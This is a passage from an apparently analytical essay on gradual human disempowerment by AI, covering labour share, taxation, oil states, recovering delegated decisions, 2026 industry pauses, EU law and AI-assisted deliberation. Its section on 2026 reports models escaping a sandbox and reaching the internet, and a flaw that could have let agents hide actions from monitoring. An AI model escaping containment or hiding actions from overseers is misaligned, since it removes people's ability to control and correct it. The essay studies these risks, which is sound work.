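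Supporters of the continuity view can reply that people have always relied on other people's judgment. Patients followed doctors' orders, clients signed what their lawyers drafted, and believers asked priests how to live. Most of these studies can't be used to answer this objection because they don't compare AI with a human adviser.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed more minds than skilled people did under the same conditions. The human persuaders were strangers, though, so the results may not apply to a family doctor or a priest whom someone has trusted for years. Separate experiments by Logg and Gallegos and their colleagues tested whether people respond differently to the same words or numbers when they think a machine produced them. Their results differ, and neither found that people always trust machines more.

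The other studies can show harm or benefit but not whether AI is worse than the human advisers it might replace. Qazi's doctors might have followed a senior colleague's wrong suggestions just as readily. The Polish doctors might also have become less alert if an experienced nurse had pointed out growths for them. Sharma and colleagues don't report how often people form distorted beliefs after talking to a friend, a priest or a fortune teller, so we can't tell whether one in 1,300 is high or low.

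They do compare the two kinds of adviser in principle. A doctor can also disempower a patient, because he controls her access to medicines and much of what she knows about her illness. The medical profession responded by training doctors in ethics and making the patient's own wishes a central principle. This supports the continuity view's claim that people can build protections against advisers they depend on. But a patient who doubts her doctor can ask another, who may have trained elsewhere and see the case differently. A second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake, because leading models often make the same errors.

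## Does political influence depend on people's economic weight?

People can keep their own judgment and still have little influence if institutions lose little by ignoring it. According to the erosion view, governments and firms listen to people largely because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which is the idea behind implicit alignment. In 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for almost five months and won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI. The studios had few other sources of scripts. If software could have written the scripts, even a strike lasting years would have hurt only the writers.

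This part of the erosion view combines an economic claim with a political one, and either could be true without the other. The first is that AI will make people's work a smaller part of the economy, and the second is that governments stop listening to people whose work and taxes they no longer need.

### How automation changes labour's share of income

The labour share is the part of a country's income that people receive for working. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Whether cheaper machines reduce the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative prices change.

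Suppose a firm spends £50 on staff and £50 on machines, and the price of machines halves. If the firm keeps its staff and buys twice as many machines (an elasticity of 1), it still spends £50 on each, so labour's share stays at 50 per cent. If machines can do most of what the staff do, the firm might buy four times as many (an elasticity of 2). It would then spend £100 on machines, and labour's share would fall to 33 per cent. If the machines are useful only when somebody operates them, the firm might buy only 1.4 times as many (an elasticity of 0.5). It would then spend about £35 on machines, and labour's share would rise to 59 per cent. Cheaper machines therefore reduce labour's share only if the elasticity is above 1.

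Wages can rise even while the labour share, workers' share of total income, falls. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces the labour share if the elasticity is above 1, but it reduces wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. New kinds of work can offset some of the fall in the labour share. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40 per cent if automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60 per cent if new tasks fully balance the automated ones. Both figures come from simulations and don't predict how many new tasks there will be.

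In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo examines a more extreme case, in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or delivering goods. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is supplementary. In his model, firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages in the model don't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker.

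In this model, workers' share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to do all the work people do. If the economy has 100 units, people can earn at most half of all income. With 900 units they can earn at most 10 per cent, and with 9,900 units at most 1 per cent, even if their wages never fall.

Restrepo also proves that total wages in this world are at least as high as before. Any group of workers could, in principle, set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside it. The proof covers workers as a whole, so some could still lose a lot. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone had to compete with AI firms for land and energy, wages could fall, although Restrepo thinks AI would help expand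 the supply of both.

He says that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the future he imagines, nobody would miss us. He raises this as a problem of meaning and purpose, but it is also a political problem, because a general strike would lose most of its force.

### Where a government gets its money

Suppose a country's income is 100. Workers earn 60, which the government taxes at 30 per cent, and owners of capital receive 40, which it taxes at 15 per cent. AI then triples the country's output, while wages and tax rates stay the same.

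| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 240 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 18 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 36 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 33% |

Nobody is poorer, and the government has more than twice as much money. But it depends on workers for a third of its revenue instead of three-quarters.

These figures may understate the fall in workers' leverage. At first, a general strike would idle the machines, so the government would lose much of its tax on capital as well as its tax on wages. If the machines can run without people, the government would lose only the wage tax, which is 18 of its 54 in tax revenue.

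Most European governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so they face a version of this problem. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled the 27 countries of the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. Output grows by 12 per cent and wages rise, but if public services keep up with demand, government deficits grow by nearly 1 per cent of the economy. Almost all of that increase comes from the shift towards more lightly taxed capital. If governments hold services at their old level, deficits shrink by 1.5 per cent of the economy. Automation on this scale would strain budgets, but governments would still rely on workers.

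The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that AI won't destroy the tax base. ITIF (2026) calculates that tax revenue would fall below its starting level only if the American labour share dropped from 57 to about 52 per cent in a single year, and that economic growth would restore the revenue by the following year. This is a good reply to the fear that governments will run out of money, but it doesn't answer the political argument, which concerns where the money comes from. In the example, revenue more than doubles while workers lose most of their importance to the government.

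In the long run, a government might not be able to rely on workers for tax revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that as capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, the most a government can raise by taxing labour approaches zero as a share of output. They recommend taxing what people buy, and later taxing AI systems' capital directly if those systems use much of the economy's output.

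A tax on purchases makes everyone who shops a taxpayer, but it would not necessarily restore people's leverage. If the government pays a man £1,000 a month and he pays £150 of it back in tax when he shops, he still costs the government £850. It depends on him for revenue only if his income comes from somewhere else, such as a job or shares.

### War, taxes and the vote

Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) makes the best-known historical argument that people gain representation when rulers depend on them. It compares how European states developed over a thousand years. Rulers who wanted to fight wars needed money, supplies and men from reluctant subjects. They could use force, but resistance made that difficult, so they often bargained. In return for taxes and soldiers, they granted rights, accepted assemblies and, much later, provided schools and pensions. In England,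 Charles I ruled without Parliament for eleven years, but in 1640 he had to summon Parliament to raise money to fight the Scots. The following year, Parliament made him accept a law requiring it to meet at least every three years.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar argument about democracy in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that countries gained stronger armies and richer economies by educating their people and giving them a say in politics, so their rivals had to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues give the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. But the Soviet Union also educated its workers and remained a one-party state for about seventy years.

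Tilly's own history includes many people whom rulers needed but did not reward. In 1653 an assembly dominated by landowning nobles gave the ruler of Brandenburg money for an army, and in return he confirmed the nobles' power over the peasants on their estates. The peasants paid the taxes and later served in the army, but they had less freedom than before. During the First World War, women worked in munitions factories in both Britain and France. Most British women over 30 gained the vote in 1918, but French women had to wait until 1944.

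This suggests that being needed by a ruler gives people influence only if they can refuse to provide what he needs. Merchants had more leverage than serfs because they could move their money abroad, while fields can't be moved. Migrants make up more than nine-tenths of Qatar's workforce today, and the country could not function without them. But employers can replace any one of them, the law restricts strikes, and they have no vote. Because Tilly compares whole countries, he also can't separate the effects of war and taxes from those of religion, trade or new ideas about rights. His history is good evidence that economic need has helped some groups win political rights, but weaker evidence that people lose those rights when the need ends.

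### States that live on oil

Political scientists have studied rentier states, which get much of their revenue from abroad, usually by selling oil, and so depend less on taxing their citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether such states are less democratic, using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It compared countries' fuel and mineral exports, as a share of GDP, with how democratic they were, controlling for factors such as income and Islam. Countries that relied more on oil were more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Mineral exports had a similar association with authoritarian rule, but farm exports did not.

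Ross offered several explanations and found at least limited support for each. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends them. It can also buy support through jobs and welfare, or pay for more police and soldiers. A country can also grow rich from oil without the social changes that usually accompany growth, such as more education and more specialised jobs.

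The tax explanation is the closest to the argument about AI, and experts on the Middle East disagree about it. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal showing that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil. But he also cites John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the region had ever led people to demand democracy, although heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside.

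A more basic difficulty is that oil countries may have been authoritarian for other reasons. Suppose one country scores 2 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, and another scores 8 throughout and never finds any. A researcher who compares the two will find that the country with oil is 6 points less democratic, but one who follows each country over time will find that oil didn't change the first country's score.

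Haber and Menaldo (2011) used the second approach in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They collected data on resource wealth and government from 1800 to 2006 and used statistical models that allow for lasting differences between countries. They found no systematic tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they came to rely on oil or minerals. If they are right, the pattern in Ross's data reflects existing differences between countries with and without oil more than any effect of oil itself.

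Andersen and Ross disputed this in a reply. They argued that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies and began to keep much more of the revenue. If so, averaging over two centuries would hide it. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross still considered the evidence robust that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, though he had taken a side in the debate he was reviewing. The erosion view requires a further claim, that a government's freedom from taxing its citizens generally ends democracy, and nobody has shown this.

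### Are oil states a fair model for democracies?

Most research on oil is about whether dictatorships become democracies, while people who worry about AI want to know whether democracies could stop being democratic. Norway had given all adults the vote by 1913, before it found its first large oil field in 1969. In Ross's ranking, it relied on oil more than Iran did in the years he used, with fuel exports worth about 13 per cent of GDP, but it has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. Its voters already had parties, courts and a free press when the money arrived, and they could insist on a share of it.

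Venezuela relied even more heavily on oil. It held competitive elections from 1958 but became authoritarian after 1999. By then its economy had been declining for two decades and many voters had lost faith in the old parties, so oil money was at most one of several causes.

Oil revenue goes more or less directly to whoever controls the state, but AI profits go first to private companies. A government that taxed these profits would depend on a few firms for revenue instead of millions of workers. The firms could threaten to move abroad or withdraw services, so they might gain much of the leverage that workers lost. Some profits might escape tax entirely. Bastani and colleagues find that the strain on public budgets is greater when foreigners own the machines, because much of the income then leaves the country.

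In another respect, the comparison with oil states may understate the risk. These states can manage without their citizens' taxes, but they still need human soldiers and officials. If AI replaced them, a ruler would have less to fear from his own staff than any oil monarch has had.

### Ownership and law as protection

People may be able to keep their influence without working if they own the machines. In the tax example, capital income rises from 40 to 240. If every household owned an equal share of that capital, all households would be much richer, and firms would still have to produce what households wanted to buy. Retired people already live partly this way. Few of them have jobs, but they have savings, pensions and votes, and politicians try not to upset them. Since 2011, British governments have generally raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and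 2.5 per cent.

Ownership is very unequal, however. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares that households own. If AI moved income from wages to shares, most people would lose influence to a minority, even if humans as a whole kept theirs.

Korinek and Lockwood discuss several ways of spreading ownership before that happens. A government could build up a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments like Norway's, and use it to buy shares in AI companies. It could also give shares directly to every citizen, or AI companies could promise to share any exceptionally large profits. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. A fund is easier to manage than millions of small holdings, but citizens depend on politicians to pay them each year. The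 government can't as easily stop the income from shares that citizens own themselves.

Wiblin put the ownership objection to Duvenaud, who replied that owners who neither produce anything nor make decisions may not keep their property. His main example was the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the new wealth went to other people. Monarchs once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads, and people might similarly own a vast machine economy without understanding or running it. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period first, but if land or energy later became scarce, others might think it wasteful to use an acre to support a few idle humans.

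Britain's aristocrats are a mixed example. Their ownership did not protect their political power. In 1911 Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to block most laws, and over the following decades heavy inheritance taxes helped force many families to sell their estates. But this took generations, nobody starved, and some of those families are still among the richest in Britain. The aristocrats also lost power to other people, many of whom had none before, so few of us would call it a loss of human control.

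Pensioners are also an imperfect test of whether people keep political influence after they stop working. Workers support generous pensions partly because they have parents and expect to retire themselves. Pensioners also live under a legal system that people run. If nearly everyone had stopped working, and AI systems drafted and enforced the laws, fewer people would defend property rights. Duvenaud admitted that the loss of these rights is "not a foregone conclusion" and that this is one of the vaguer parts of his argument.

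He also doubts that votes and protests would be enough. Most people today have jobs, so they can't block roads all day. If 30 or 40 per cent of adults had nothing to do but campaign for larger payments, he thinks governments would restrict their freedom to keep order. Governments would also have less reason to let people move freely once nobody needed to get to work. Wiblin pointed out that this argument assumes people would have more power to make trouble than they have now. A government that still had to win elections might find it easier to raise the payments than to fight a third of the electorate.

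### Jobs and business adoption so far

The most dramatic economic predictions haven't come true. ITIF reported in May 2026 that the American labour share was 57 per cent. The share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year over 73 years, and at that rate it would take about 50 years to reach 52 per cent. Most of the decline happened before modern AI existed, so it can't be used to measure AI's effect. The slow average is also weak evidence about the future if machines become able to do much more of what people do.

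Some evidence suggests that AI has harmed young workers. In a 2025 paper, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed payroll records covering millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to employment in less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. Their data ended in 2024, before firms had much experience with AI agents.

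Business use was also limited but growing fast. In mid-2025 about 9 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, more than twice the share in autumn 2023. The question left out other uses, such as writing job advertisements, and the figure will have dated quickly. The figure also counts a bakery that uses a chatbot once a fortnight the same as a bank that has automated its lending, so it is of little use for judging how many workers a firm could manage without.

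None of this shows that people have lost political leverage. Workers still receive more than half of American income, and governments still tax them heavily. Falling employment among young people may be an early sign of lost bargaining power, but nobody has shown that it has made politicians less responsive to them. Researchers would struggle to detect such a change, since they can't agree on whose wishes American policy followed even before AI was widespread. Political rights may also outlast the economic conditions that helped people win them, so a government could need its citizens much less for years before treating them differently.

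## Can people take back delegated decisions, or use AI to gain control?

In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades. The model lowered about 39 per cent of teachers' proposed grades. Students protested, and four days after the results came out, the government let them have their teachers' grades instead. By contrast, the Australian government took more than four years to stop using income averaging in its Robodebt scheme.

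The English government could change course quickly because the harm was obvious to everyone on the same morning and the government already had the teachers' grades on file. Other institutions may have no such fallback. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence to AI could become "effectively irreversible".

### Why control might be hard to recover

An organisation may have the legal right and physical access to switch off an AI system but no workable way to operate without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as losing effective control while keeping formal authority. It can happen because staff have forgotten how to do the work, the old procedures are gone, only the supplier understands the system, or the people who object have too little power.

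When a Finnish IT firm with almost 1,000 employees replaced its accounting software in 2015, it discovered how much its staff had forgotten. For over a decade, the software had calculated how the firm's equipment lost value and had filled in the tax forms. The new, more general system left most of this work to the accountants. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the accountants couldn't say which features they needed because they didn't know everything the old software had done. The firm turned down one function as a luxury. The balance sheet later stopped matching, and the accountants found that nobody had made a necessary adjustment for two years.

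They recovered, though. They studied the rules, copied the old software's forms into spreadsheets, wrote manuals and took courses. For the hardest cases they paid the old supplier for advice. The study covers one firm and only three people who had used both systems, but it shows that people can regain a lost skill. They had help from the supplier and the course teachers, who still understood the work but might not have if every firm had automated it completely. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations that remove a system often expect human abilities to return by themselves.

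The time needed to rebuild lost expertise depends on how many experts are left. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has 200 people who can judge loan applications when it automates the work, and that 15 per cent of those remaining leave each year. After ten years, 39 are left. If every expert, including the newly trained, can train two others every two years, and nobody else leaves, the bank has more than 200 again within four years. After twenty years only eight are left, and rebuilding takes six years. In this example, the bank can rebuild its expertise as long as at least one expert remains.

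An institution's ability to take back decisions also depends on its procedures and suppliers. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) lists evidence that an institution could replace a system in practice: a tested transfer of its data, a funded continuity plan, and staff who still know the work. The institution also needs a way to get well-founded complaints to someone who can change the contract. A supplier may make both harder by designing its product so that switching is expensive, or by refusing audits to protect trade secrets. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) therefore recommends that governments write audit rights and the ability to switch into their contracts, and consider building their own systems for core functions.

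These precautions cost money, so somebody has to persuade the people in charge to pay for them. Kulveit and colleagues think that objectors could lose the power to do this. A state with advanced AI might predict protests and break them up before they put any pressure on it, and people could no longer fall back on revolution. If this happens, people could know how to take a decision back and still be unable to make anyone do it.

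### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what people do when they feel threatened. He argues that every feedback in these stories is positive, meaning that each change strengthens itself. For instance, a bank that saves money by dismissing its reviewers has more to spend on lobbying, and wins looser rules that let it dismiss more. Jedlička wants the stories to include negative feedback, in which a change provokes resistance. Angry borrowers might organise, win an election and force the bank to hire reviewers again.

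Jedlička expects such resistance partly because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He also expects countries to take different paths, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. A permanent loss of control everywhere would require all of them to fail. A warning that people will lose control could also lead them to prevent it, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development.

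The objection is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether states could restrain markets and explain why they think this would only move the problem. But they say little about organised conflict, and some historical evidence supports Jedlička's view that people rarely accept such changes quietly. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

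Resistance does not always restore control. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile machines stayed. The farm labourers had more success, although the courts transported hundreds of them to Australia. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Jedlička himself acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and that people could still lose control permanently. He also warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they have so far. His argument gives reason to think a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely, but he doesn't specify when resistance would succeed.

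### How long earlier corrections took

The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave the best-known account of a society correcting itself. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that nineteenth-century governments deliberately extended markets to land, labour and money, and that people then protected themselves with factory laws, trade unions, tariffs and central banks. He called this a double movement. Workers, landowners and businessmen had no common plan for this protection, and each group defended itself against the market's effects on its own members.

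Chimney sweeping shows how slow such protection could be. British master sweeps sent small boys up narrow flues, where some got stuck and suffocated. In 1775 the surgeon Percivall Pott linked soot to a cancer common among sweeps. Parliament set a minimum age of eight for apprentices in 1788, and in 1840 it banned anyone under 21 from climbing chimneys. Brushes that could do the job had existed since the early 1800s, but masters widely ignored these laws because hardly anyone enforced them, and an unknown number of boys died. In 1875, after a boy named George Brewster died in a flue near Cambridge, Parliament required sweeps to get a licence from the police, and the practice finally ended, 87 years after the first law.

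A similar delay might be tolerable for some harms from AI, although the victims would suffer in the meantime. The sweeps' boys couldn't vote or strike, but the delay did not weaken the people who eventually helped them. Between 1788 and 1875, Parliament became more representative and newspapers reached more readers. A slow correction works if courts, voters and journalists are at least as strong at the end as at the beginning. On the erosion view, AI would weaken them during the delay.

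The speed at which AI changes is a further difficulty. Chimneys changed little between 1788 and 1875, so the evidence against climbing them didn't go out of date. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one issue of a weekly newsletter, mentions new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A four-year investigation would probably describe a model that hardly anyone still used.

Polanyi thought that the pace of a change could matter as much as its direction. When English landlords enclosed common fields for sheep, the Tudor kings slowed the enclosures but failed to stop them, and he believed the delay gave displaced villagers time to find other work. He also argued that the conflict between markets and the measures people took to protect themselves from markets helped to bring about fascism. A revolt against AI might similarly take power from companies and give it to a dictator.

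### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

Events in 2026 partly test Jedlička's view, because people tried to slow AI down before any permanent loss of control. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. They also wrote that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Competition similarly discouraged the two banks from keeping their reviewers.

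The letter asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and its signatories disagreed about whether they would want to use that ability, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One Google employee thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea in statements to CNN (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

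OpenAI soon slowed down on its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. In September, another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found.

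OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before the announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had described weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

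Anthropic's slowdown was still under way in early December. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment and was not responding to an incident. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can tell when the work is good enough to continue. The post accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic also mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic still released new models in November.

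The companies are also designing the measures they would use to decide when to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect later training, so a company could in principle stay below the limit and still make its models much more capable.

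The government took part in the White House accord of 29 September, but not as a regulator. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a committee of each company's board review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to "aim" for the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation of several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. That would give a public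 body more power over the companies than the accord does.

These events partly support Jedlička, because people did react, and some gave up time in a race they wanted to win. But executives decided when to stop and restart, and voters had no part in either decision. The employees who signed the letter had influence partly because their companies still needed their work, and the erosion view expects people to lose that kind of influence. The pauses also affected only the training and testing of new models, and did not lead any bank or welfare office to take back decisions it had delegated to AI.

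Amodei has asked for laws that would turn some of this into public control. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one; Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days.

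### Legal rights to a human decision

European law already gives people some power over individual decisions. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract or if the person explicitly agrees, but it must then let them obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision. EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

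If the woman who wanted a van had applied to a German bank, Article 22 would have covered a refusal by a model acting alone. European data protection authorities say a bank can't avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the model recommends, because the clerk must have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

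Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, including most systems that score people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 14 doesn't give applicants a right to a review. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

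Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, but for at least 16 months longer than planned, a bank can use a model that was not designed for effective oversight.

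Even when both laws apply, they will protect people only if reviewers use their own judgment. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* recommends random audits to find reviewers who approve recommendations faster than they could check them. For the most serious decisions, it suggests requiring officials to write their own reasons. Applicants also need the time and knowledge to use their rights. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that needless paperwork and confusing appeals are hardest on people with the least time, money and power.

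### Can AI give people more collective control?

AI could also help people jointly make decisions they now leave to others. The best-known system tested for this is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described in *Science* in October 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that laws are legitimate when free and equal citizens could agree to them through discussion.

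Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then combined the predicted rankings to choose a statement. The members criticised it, and the system revised it. In experiments with over 5,700 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The revised statements also took account of minority criticisms.

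The advantage over the human mediators was modest, and those mediators were other participants, not professionals. Group members did not talk to each other, and nothing they agreed on took effect. People may also be reluctant to use such tools. In a 2025 experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse.

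Taiwan tried something similar in March 2024, when about 450 citizens discussed fraudulent online advertisements in small video groups, with software moderating and summarising the discussions. That July the legislature passed a law making platforms responsible for checking advertisers. Legislators might have acted anyway, because scam advertisements were already unpopular. But unlike the British groups' statements, the citizens' proposals reached people with the authority to adopt them.

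The AI proxies that might vote for busy citizens would need to know what those citizens think. In a 2024 experiment, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. A proxy as accurate as the model would give the wrong answer on about three questions in ten, and the citizen it represents might not notice. It would also repeat opinions the citizen already held, whereas a good representative sometimes tells people that new facts should change their minds.

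Scrutinising government may be an easier use of AI, because people can check the results. Few citizens could watch all the hearings of California's legislature, but the news organisation CalMatters runs a database that uses AI to transcribe them. In 2024 its journalists used the database's voting records, which anyone can look up, to show that Democratic legislators voted "no" less than 1 per cent of the time. The legislators often killed bills by not voting, which made it harder for voters to hold them responsible.

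A more ambitious idea is to design AI systems that try to preserve people's power. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) measure a person's power by how many different goals she could achieve, and how reliably, whether or not she wants to achieve them. If she were certain to achieve whichever of eight goals she chose, she would have log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If she had only an even chance, she would have log₂ (8 × 0.5²) = 1 bit under their preferred settings. The system tries to increase a long-term total that gives extra weight to the people with the least power. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would therefore avoid irreversible changes and let people correct it. The idea is still theoretical, and one difficulty is that a system that decides how to distribute power among people would itself have a great deal of power.

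Many people who welcome AI's help with research or drafting object to letting it make the judgment. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) bases a version of this objection on Habermas's work. An institution can repair trust by explaining itself, admitting a mistake and asking people to accept it again, but an AI system can't do this, so people have to repair trust from outside. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* judges delegation by whether people can still set the goals, connect the results to reasons they can use, object, and manage without the system when dependence becomes dangerous. Newcomers need to practise on hard cases, which are the ones an organisation is most tempted to give to a machine.

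By these standards, voters still judge for themselves when they use the Californian database, but not when a proxy votes without asking them. The Habermas Machine is harder to classify. Its users criticise the drafts and can reject the result, but the machine selects which compromises they see, so whoever runs it controls the agenda. The group could limit that power by letting members add their own statements or by getting drafts from a second mediator built on a different model.

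## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

The easiest things to measure about AI are how many people use it, how much time it saves and what share of the work it does. All three figures can rise whether people are gaining control or losing it. Suppose two welfare offices start using AI to draft their decisions and report the same figures, including ten hours saved per caseworker each week. In the first office, caseworkers spend those hours meeting claimants and checking the drafts. The second office dismisses a quarter of its caseworkers, and the rest approve drafts they haven't read.

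The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* criticizes many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment because, even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would be glad of the help. The post suggests adding interviews with users and checking whether people can still predict how a system will behave. Interviews have limits because people may not notice a loss, as the good ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude users suggest.

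Figures from AI companies have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that "led" means Claude did most of a task while a person supervised, corrected and approved it. The person could do all that without understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues also found that people now write fewer review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects. This may be because reviewers are overwhelmed, or because the code is better and needs fewer comments.

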